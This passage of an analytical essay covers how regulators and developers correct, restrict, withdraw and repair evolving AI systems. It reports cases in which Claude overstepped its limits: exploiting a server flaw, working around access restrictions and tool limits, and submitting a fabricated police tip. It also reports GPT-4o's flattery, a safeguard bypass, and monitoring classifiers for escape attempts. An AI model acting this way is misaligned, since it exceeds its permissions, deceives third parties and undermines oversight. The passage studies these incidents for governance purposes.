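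*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, gives examples that are harder to classify. In one, a retailer retrains its recruitment software on the latest twelve months of applications, and the results shift slightly between demographic groups. In another, the retailer leaves the model unchanged but lowers the score a candidate needs to be shortlisted. Either change could alter who gets a job. How such changes are classified depends largely on what the first assessment covered, which gives providers a reason to draft it broadly. If authorities accept very broad plans, a system's ranking of two values could reverse without anyone outside the company examining the result.

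A planned change can also disrupt other systems. In another of CERRE's examples, one program estimates each patient's surgical risk, and a second uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward afterwards. Under an approved plan, the first program's provider makes it more accurate for older patients. The scores now mean something different from those used to test the second program, which may raise alarms too late even though it hasn't changed. The update may not count as a substantial modification of either program. Only the hospital is certain to know that the two are connected, so it should tell both providers and test the combination after each update.

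When CERRE published its paper in June 2026, the European Commission was still preparing guidelines on these issues. The guidelines need to address an awkward result of the rules, which is that a developer may need a new assessment after repairing an unforeseen conflict but doesn't need one when the system learns a worse ranking within its planned limits.

### Whether it is still the same system

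Ferrario (2026) argues in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* that the rule on substantial modification is a rule about identity, because it determines when a changed system is no longer the one the provider assessed. In the paper's main example, a hospital uses a triage tool that eleven other institutions also license. During a respiratory outbreak that affects mostly older patients, the provider retrains the tool overnight for about a month and adds a new kind of explanation and rules against age disparities. The hospital's own engineers make further changes that the provider doesn't supervise. The tool's accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists that it is the same system, but many clinicians disagree and want a full reassessment.

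Ferrario adapts a theory of artefacts by the philosophers Massimiliano Carrara and Pieter Vermaas. On this account, an AI system remains the same over time if three things stay the same:

- its function, meaning what it is for;
- its trustworthiness profile, the set of commitments that define working properly, such as accuracy, fairness and clear explanations;
- its trustworthiness level, a measure of how well it meets those commitments overall.

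The new fairness rules and explanations change the triage tool's profile, so the tool is now a different system unless the provider planned those changes in advance.

The same test can be used to decide whether two copies count as one system at a given moment. Ferrario finds no such test in the Act for high-risk systems that are not part of a regulated product. If an authority orders a correction under Article 79 and twelve hospitals each have a different version of the tool, the authority has to decide which versions the order covers and whether one repair will work in all of them. Ferrario's test would at least require the company to document how the versions differ.

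The weak point is the combined score, which can hide a shift in priority between conflicting commitments. Ferrario prefers it because judging each commitment separately would set off alerts over trivial changes. Suppose a home-care robot scores 9 out of 10 for preventing falls and 5 for respecting refusals, and after a month of learning it scores 5 and 9. With equal weights, the average is 7 both times, so the robot counts as the same system although its priorities have reversed. Ferrario wants providers to publish and justify their weights, which would help an auditor notice the problem. A better safeguard would be to keep the combined score but also set a separate minimum for each requirement known to conflict with another.

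### Whether to release a system that may unlearn its corrections

The simplest way to keep a correction in place is to stop the system from learning. A frozen system can't relearn the old behaviour, its copies stay alike, and the version in use is the one the regulator approved.

The Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), strengthens the case. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. The dilemma applies to software that keeps learning in use, even though a developer can update a million copies overnight. By the time a conflict comes to light, each copy may have learned something different, and its users may rely on what it has learned.

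But freezing has serious drawbacks. In Ferrario's outbreak, a frozen triage tool would keep assessing older patients using data from before the disease arrived. In one of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings so that it can serve patients with a condition for which it previously had too little data. Freezing the software would leave those patients with worse recommendations. A frozen ranking of two values can also become a bad one as circumstances change, without anyone deciding that it should.

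These are good reasons to update a system, but they rarely require it to update itself. The developer can usually freeze each version, learn from its use, and release a tested replacement every month or so, so learning in use should be compared with frequent tested updates. In an outbreak, learning in use would probably let a triage tool adapt a few weeks sooner, and doctors can overrule the tool while they wait for a tested update. Learning in use may provide most of the value of a spam filter, because spammers change their methods daily, or of an artificial hand that adapts to its wearer's muscles.

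A developer should release a system that can unlearn the correction of a serious conflict only if the developer can detect the loss and restore the correction before anyone is likely to be hurt. For the home-care robot, a fixed limit on distance and a check every second night could meet this condition. The robot could also keep learning its user's voice and the layout of the flat while its response to refusals stays frozen. Keeping one behaviour frozen while others change is harder inside one large model, where retraining has side effects, so the limit may have to be in a separate program that overrides the model.

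This condition only helps with conflicts the developer already knows about. For the others, a developer can follow Collingridge's advice to prefer technologies that remain easy to correct if they turn out badly. This means keeping every earlier version, recording what each copy has learned, and starting with a small release. If a conflict appears after a month in 50 homes, the company can visit every user and restore every robot. After three years in 50,000 homes, many people may have stopped asking their relatives to stay the night because they rely on what the robot has learned to do.

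## Restriction, withdrawal and repair when no correction will do

When restoring an earlier version of a system wouldn't resolve a conflict acceptably and nobody yet knows how to write a version that would, the developer and the deployer have three fallback duties. They should restrict the system while they look for a correction, withdraw it if restriction leaves too much danger or no correction is coming, and repair the harm it has done. Repair comes last because it continues after the system is gone, but it should begin as soon as they learn that somebody has been harmed.

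### Restricting a system while looking for a fix

Anthropic imposed a restriction of this kind in October 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action that Claude took during tests and internal use:

- It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
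- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal, notified the agencies and briefed the White House. A Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), explains that most of the cases involved what Anthropic calls persistence. When Claude couldn't finish a task as instructed, it worked around the limit instead of stopping.

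This is the conflict between finishing a task and respecting a limit, and Microsoft's draft code puts the limit first. The conflict was weak in the tests because nobody suffers if a test exercise is left undone.

According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a homicide tip that read, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." Claude had seen nobody. The case involved no real conflict, because no duty to finish a task could justify making up a witness account.

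Anthropic switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it had checked its security and monitoring. It could do this at once because it didn't need to know why Claude had behaved as it did. As with Waymo's pauses, the drawback is that a model kept off real websites produces no evidence of how it behaves on them. Tests on copies of websites can replace some of that evidence.

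The restriction also covered only evaluations, while customers' agents went on using the live web. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions, naming the target and the permitted actions, might have prevented some of the failures. But people give agents vague tasks every day, so the company also relies on training and on classifiers, programs that recognise particular kinds of behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that watches for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is a much narrower restriction than cutting off the internet, but it works only on behaviour the classifier recognises, and it probably wouldn't recognise a politely worded false tip as an escape attempt.

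### The delay in noticing

The false tip went to Philadelphia police in July, and they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026). The site had marked the tip as spam; otherwise, detectives might have spent those two months looking for a suspect who didn't exist.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The company found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts, so the company didn't discover the fourth, from January 2026, until August. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged. The review found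 no other case of similar or greater severity.

The scale explains part of the delay, since no staff could read 481 million transcripts. But a developer that lets its models act on real websites has chosen to produce more actions than it can check, so it should limit those actions to what its monitoring can cover. It could also help outsiders detect problems. Claude left the name and contact fields on the police form blank, so the police had nobody to ask. If agents had to identify themselves and their developer on every form they submitted, the recipient of a strange message could report it the same day.

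### What it takes to stop a system

People often talk about stopping AI as if it only took a switch. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez, a law professor, argues that it also takes institutions, and analyses any arrangement for stopping a technology along four dimensions:

- Technical affordances: what can people stop, how quickly, and with what side effects?
- Interruption authority: who may stop it, and over whose objections?
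- Epistemic triggers: what evidence is enough to justify a stop?
- Epistemic standing: whose knowledge counts?

All four questions are easy to answer for an escalator, because anyone can see the danger and anyone may press the stop button. Even so, in February 2026 riders at a station near Boston passed a man trapped in an escalator for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it, and the man died ten days later.

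With AI agents, the power, authority and knowledge needed for correction are usually split among different parties. Anthropic had the power and authority to stop Claude from sending tips, but did not know about the one in Philadelphia. The police who had the tip could not know that it came from Claude.

The parts of an agent also run in different places. Its developer can stop the model from producing text, but the program that acts on that text may still carry out earlier instructions. A deployer can cut off one tool, but the program may switch to another. Perez identifies six places where someone could intervene, from the model down to the power supply, and different firms usually control them.

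### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez used the AI Incident Database, which Mumtaz and colleagues had also studied, to find out what happens in practice. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classified 1,400 incidents. Perez then excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 (80%) |
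| A private decision, such as a company withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a government or agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| An automatic cut-off inside the system | 32 |

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. For systems that act with little supervision, technology was missing more often, in 30 of 35 cases.

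The finding that most incidents involved no stop is fairly solid. In about 80% of incidents, the two models agreed on what, if anything, stopped the system. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.46, but kappa tends to understate agreement when most cases fall into one category. Perez set the rules for resolving disagreements before applying them to the whole collection. Resolving the contested cases the other way would have raised the share without a stop to about 86%.

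However, a developer may have corrected its system properly after an incident in the "nothing" row, because Perez doesn't count a later patch as a stop. It is also hard to decide consistently what counts as a stop. A shopping mall docked its security robots within days of one colliding with a child, and this doesn't count because the harm was already complete, but Uber's suspension of its test programme after one of its cars killed a pedestrian does. As in Mumtaz's study, problems that somebody stopped quietly are mostly missing.

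The findings about what was missing are weaker. The models agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60% of incidents, with a kappa of 0.32. Perez also had them classify deepfakes and other fabricated content as a legal gap, reasoning that the law provides no adequate duty or remedy. Someone who thinks the main obstacle is that software can't reliably detect such content would classify many of those cases as technical. Two models from rival companies can also make the same mistake. Perez checked 24 incidents on which they had agreed, deliberately choosing hard ones, and had to change the classification of five.

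The collection ends in May 2026, before that summer's incidents with AI agents, and only 120 of its 1,213 incidents involved systems that act with little supervision. So it is better evidence about chatbots, deepfakes and risk scores than about the agents that worry Perez most.

### What the law provides

Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping, and only three of those, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to a running system. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve, or when the system may start again. A bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown and would require the developer to preserve the model's weights and records.

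The ratio of seven to forty exaggerates the gap. Thirteen of the forty are American state statutes on companion chatbots, and counting these similar laws as one would make the ratio seven to 28. The survey also excludes vehicle law, under which California suspended Cruise's permits and barred Waymo from freeways. Regulators can already stop a robotaxi, but a language model agent that misbehaves on other people's websites is much less likely to come under a law that lets anyone stop it quickly.

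### The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable's classifiers passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic released the two separately to try to deal with a moral conflict, since knowledge that helps a defender or a drug developer can also help an attacker.

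Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from both models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. NTD's *Anthropic Abruptly Disables 2 Claude Models After US Bans Use* quotes Anthropic as saying it understood that the government believed it had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. The Bridge Chronicle's *Anthropic Suspends Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Tools* (2026) reported that the order raised questions about how far businesses can rely on cloud-based AI.

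Perez uses the episode to show that technical capacity isn't enough, because Anthropic could cut off access but the parties disputed who should decide and on what evidence. Anthropic also had no way to cut off only some of its users, so it responded to an order about foreign nationals by withdrawing access worldwide. A developer that wants to restrict a system narrowly has to prepare before release, for example by making it possible to switch off one function or one kind of request.

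Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 in stages. It redeployed the model worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after withdrawing it, once it had trained a classifier that blocked the demonstrated bypass. That condition was clear, and others could test it. But blocking one bypass is weak evidence that the classifier will block others, just as replaying known violations is weak evidence that a robotaxi will stop for every school bus. Outsiders should try variations on the bypass before a model returns. Somebody should also count the legitimate researchers the classifier blocks.

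As with a robotaxi fix, it is best to set the conditions for resuming in advance. Anthropic did something like this when it paused some training and reassigned some teams after its security incidents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each team had to meet certain security criteria before returning to its earlier role. Such criteria also protect a company from an official who might never let it resume for fear of blame.

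The developer shouldn't be the only judge of whether it has met the conditions, since it profits from resuming. But a government that orders a withdrawal should say what is wrong. In the Fable 5 case, the government disclosed no specific national security finding. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law. That demand is reasonable even in an emergency, because the government can give its reasons a few days after the order.

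### Model weights that nobody can call back

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 because users reached it over the internet and never had the weights. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, and removing the files from their websites doesn't delete the copies people have already made. Suppose 50,000 people have downloaded a model and 99% of them delete it when asked. The other 500 can keep using it and make new copies, and they are likely to include the people who most want the behaviour that the developer regrets.

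A court order to delete a model wouldn't guarantee that every copy was gone. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo company Everalbum delete models it had built with its users' biometric data, and confirm the deletion under penalty of perjury. Perez points out that outsiders can't readily check such a deletion, because weights are quick to copy and further training can make a derived model hard to recognise. With open weights, the authorities would have to find thousands of holders instead of one company. None of the forty instruments Perez surveyed addresses the websites that distribute models.

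A developer can't withdraw a model's weights once they are public, so it has to do more before publishing them. It should test what people could retrain the model to do, since they can remove its safeguards. It could also offer the model only through its own servers for the first few months, when many conflicts will come to light and it can still withdraw the model. This would delay researchers and small companies that need the weights, so it makes most sense for the most capable models. After publishing the weights, the developer can still warn users, release a corrected version and ask hosting companies to stop offering the old one.

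Open weights also protect users, because nobody can take away a model they rely on or change it without telling them. Many GPT-4o users would have welcomed that protection.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI took GPT-4o away from ChatGPT's users twice. In August 2025 it replaced the model with GPT-5 without warning. Many users objected that they had lost a companion or a familiar way of working, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised plenty of notice before any later retirement. On 29 January 2026 the company announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, about two weeks later. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but given ChatGPT's size that was probably hundreds of thousands of people.

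OpenAI had good reasons to retire GPT-4o. The version it rolled back in April 2025 had flattered people and encouraged their delusions, and families later sued over suicides that they blamed on conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o may have been harming some of the people most attached to it. If so, their objections don't show that OpenAI should have kept the model, but they do show that losing it could hurt them.

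OpenAI therefore faced a new moral conflict between protecting people from a model and not suddenly taking away something they depended on. In Perez's account of chemical plants, operators can't just cut the power to a reactor, because an abrupt stop can cause the release they want to prevent. They follow a planned sequence instead. A developer could similarly give users several months' notice, let them try the replacement alongside the old model, and offer human support to those in distress.

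Each extra month before a model is withdrawn exposes more people to whatever was wrong with it. If a model is encouraging suicide, the developer should withdraw it at once and put its effort into supporting the people who lose it. If the problem is milder, or the developer mainly wants to save money, two weeks is too short. OpenAI also had a stronger duty than a company whose customers happen to become fond of its product, because it had partly trained the model on users' approval, which probably helped create the attachment.

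Publishing GPT-4o's weights would have satisfied many of the objectors. But it would also have left the model permanently available to the people it harmed, with nobody monitoring their conversations.

### Why withdrawal and reversal are not enough

Stopping an agent doesn't recall the messages it has sent or reverse the payments it has made. Some of this can be undone, but Wong and Rieder (2025), in *When Algorithms Fail*, argue that even withdrawing a harmful system and reversing its decisions leaves part of the harm unaddressed. They point out that failures are normal in complex systems, yet most research and regulation is about preventing harm, with little attention to people whom an algorithm has already harmed.

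One example is the grading of British A-levels in 2020, when the pandemic prevented students from sitting the exams. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, wanted grades to stay comparable with those of earlier years. Its algorithm combined teachers' rankings of their students with each school's past results, and in England it lowered almost 40% of the grades that teachers had proposed. This created a moral conflict. Keeping the standard steady was fair to students from other years, but an excellent student at a school with poor past results could lose a grade she deserved. After protests, the government abandoned the algorithm four days after results day and let students have the grades their teachers had proposed.

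Students in many other countries also take British A-levels. Wong and Rieder look at Bangladesh, where the affair had lasting effects on students and teachers. They build on the idea of an "algorithmic imprint", which Upol Ehsan and colleagues introduced in 2022 to describe effects that persist after an algorithm is gone. For example, a corrected certificate doesn't restore a university place that was given to someone else, or a student's trust in those who set the grades.

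Drawing on the philosopher Margaret Walker, Wong and Rieder call for moral repair, which has six elements:

1. Identify those responsible and hold them to account, including developers, deployers and whoever authorised the system.
2. Have them acknowledge the harm and address it, through compensation and reversed decisions but also through admissions, apologies and assurances that it won't happen again.
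3. Reaffirm the moral standards that the system violated, or recognise that adequate ones were missing.
4. Restore people's confidence that those who design and run such systems will respect these standards.
5. Rebuild reasonable hope that those who uphold the standards deserve trust.
6. Reconnect the people who did wrong with those they harmed, which may be difficult after a serious injury.

The first two elements are the most useful for defining a duty, because an organisation can carry them out and outsiders can check that it has. The last three depend on how other people respond. A company can deserve trust without getting it, and one that aims to restore trust may be tempted to spend money on publicity instead of compensation. How much repair is due also depends on the harm. The Philadelphia police needed a prompt, honest explanation of the false tip, but they hardly needed a process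 of reconciliation.

Wong and Rieder want assurances that the harm won't recur, but a developer can't honestly give them if the conflict will come up again and no revision can remove it. The developer can instead say how often it expects the conflict to return, what it is doing to make that rarer, and what it will pay the next person harmed. If it can't defend keeping the system in use on those terms, it should withdraw the system.

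Wong and Rieder also write of "wrongdoers", but in a genuine dilemma there may be none. The moral residue remains, so the organisation still owes the people harmed an explanation, and often compensation, even if it did nothing wrong.

### Who can apologise for a system

Language models often apologise, but their apologies can't repair a harm. Someone who apologises for a harm admits what happened, accepts responsibility, and promises to act differently. A chatbot can produce the words, but only the people who run or revise it can keep that promise, because the chatbot doesn't control its next round of training and usually has no part in the next user's conversation.

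Blaming the system is no better. In August 2020 the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades. But the algorithm had done roughly what its designers intended, keeping grades close to those of earlier years, and officials had approved it.

The apology should come from someone with the authority to make the promised changes. If patients collapse while waiting because of how a triage tool ranked them, the hospital's director should apologise to them, and the firm that built the tool should admit its part. The nurse on duty can express sympathy but can't promise to change the ranking. Neither the hospital nor the firm has to wait for a finding of guilt, since on Goetze's account developers can owe an apology for what their systems do even when they are not to blame.

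Lawyers often advise against apologising in case a court treats the apology as a confession. In England and Wales, an apology has not in itself counted as an admission of negligence since 2006, and many American states protect at least some expressions of sympathy by doctors. Legislators could extend such protection to developers everywhere, as long as it covers only the apology and not the facts that come with it. Otherwise a company could keep damaging evidence out of court by putting it in a letter of apology.

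### When the duty ends

The duty to restrict a system ends when a correction has passed the tests set for it, or when the developer withdraws the system. After a withdrawal, the developer still has to help users move to an alternative and make sure no copies under its control remain in use. If the model's weights are open, the developer's duties may never end completely, because people could still be running the model decades later. By then the developer may be able to do little more than keep a public warning in place and answer reports of new problems.

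The duty to repair can't depend on forgiveness. People who have suffered a serious injury are entitled to stay angry, and a company can't oblige them to accept its apology. The company meets its duty when it has told them the truth, offered fair compensation and done what it promised. If new effects of the same harm appear later, the company has more to do, even if the legal time limit for a claim has passed.

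Closing a business ends some of these duties but not others. Once Cruise's cars were off the road, nobody needed to correct their software, but that did not help the woman one of them had dragged. Cruise had settled with her in 2024, while it could still pay. A small developer may fail before the people it harmed learn what happened. It should therefore carry insurance that continues to pay after it closes, and leave its records with someone who will answer questions from the people it harmed.
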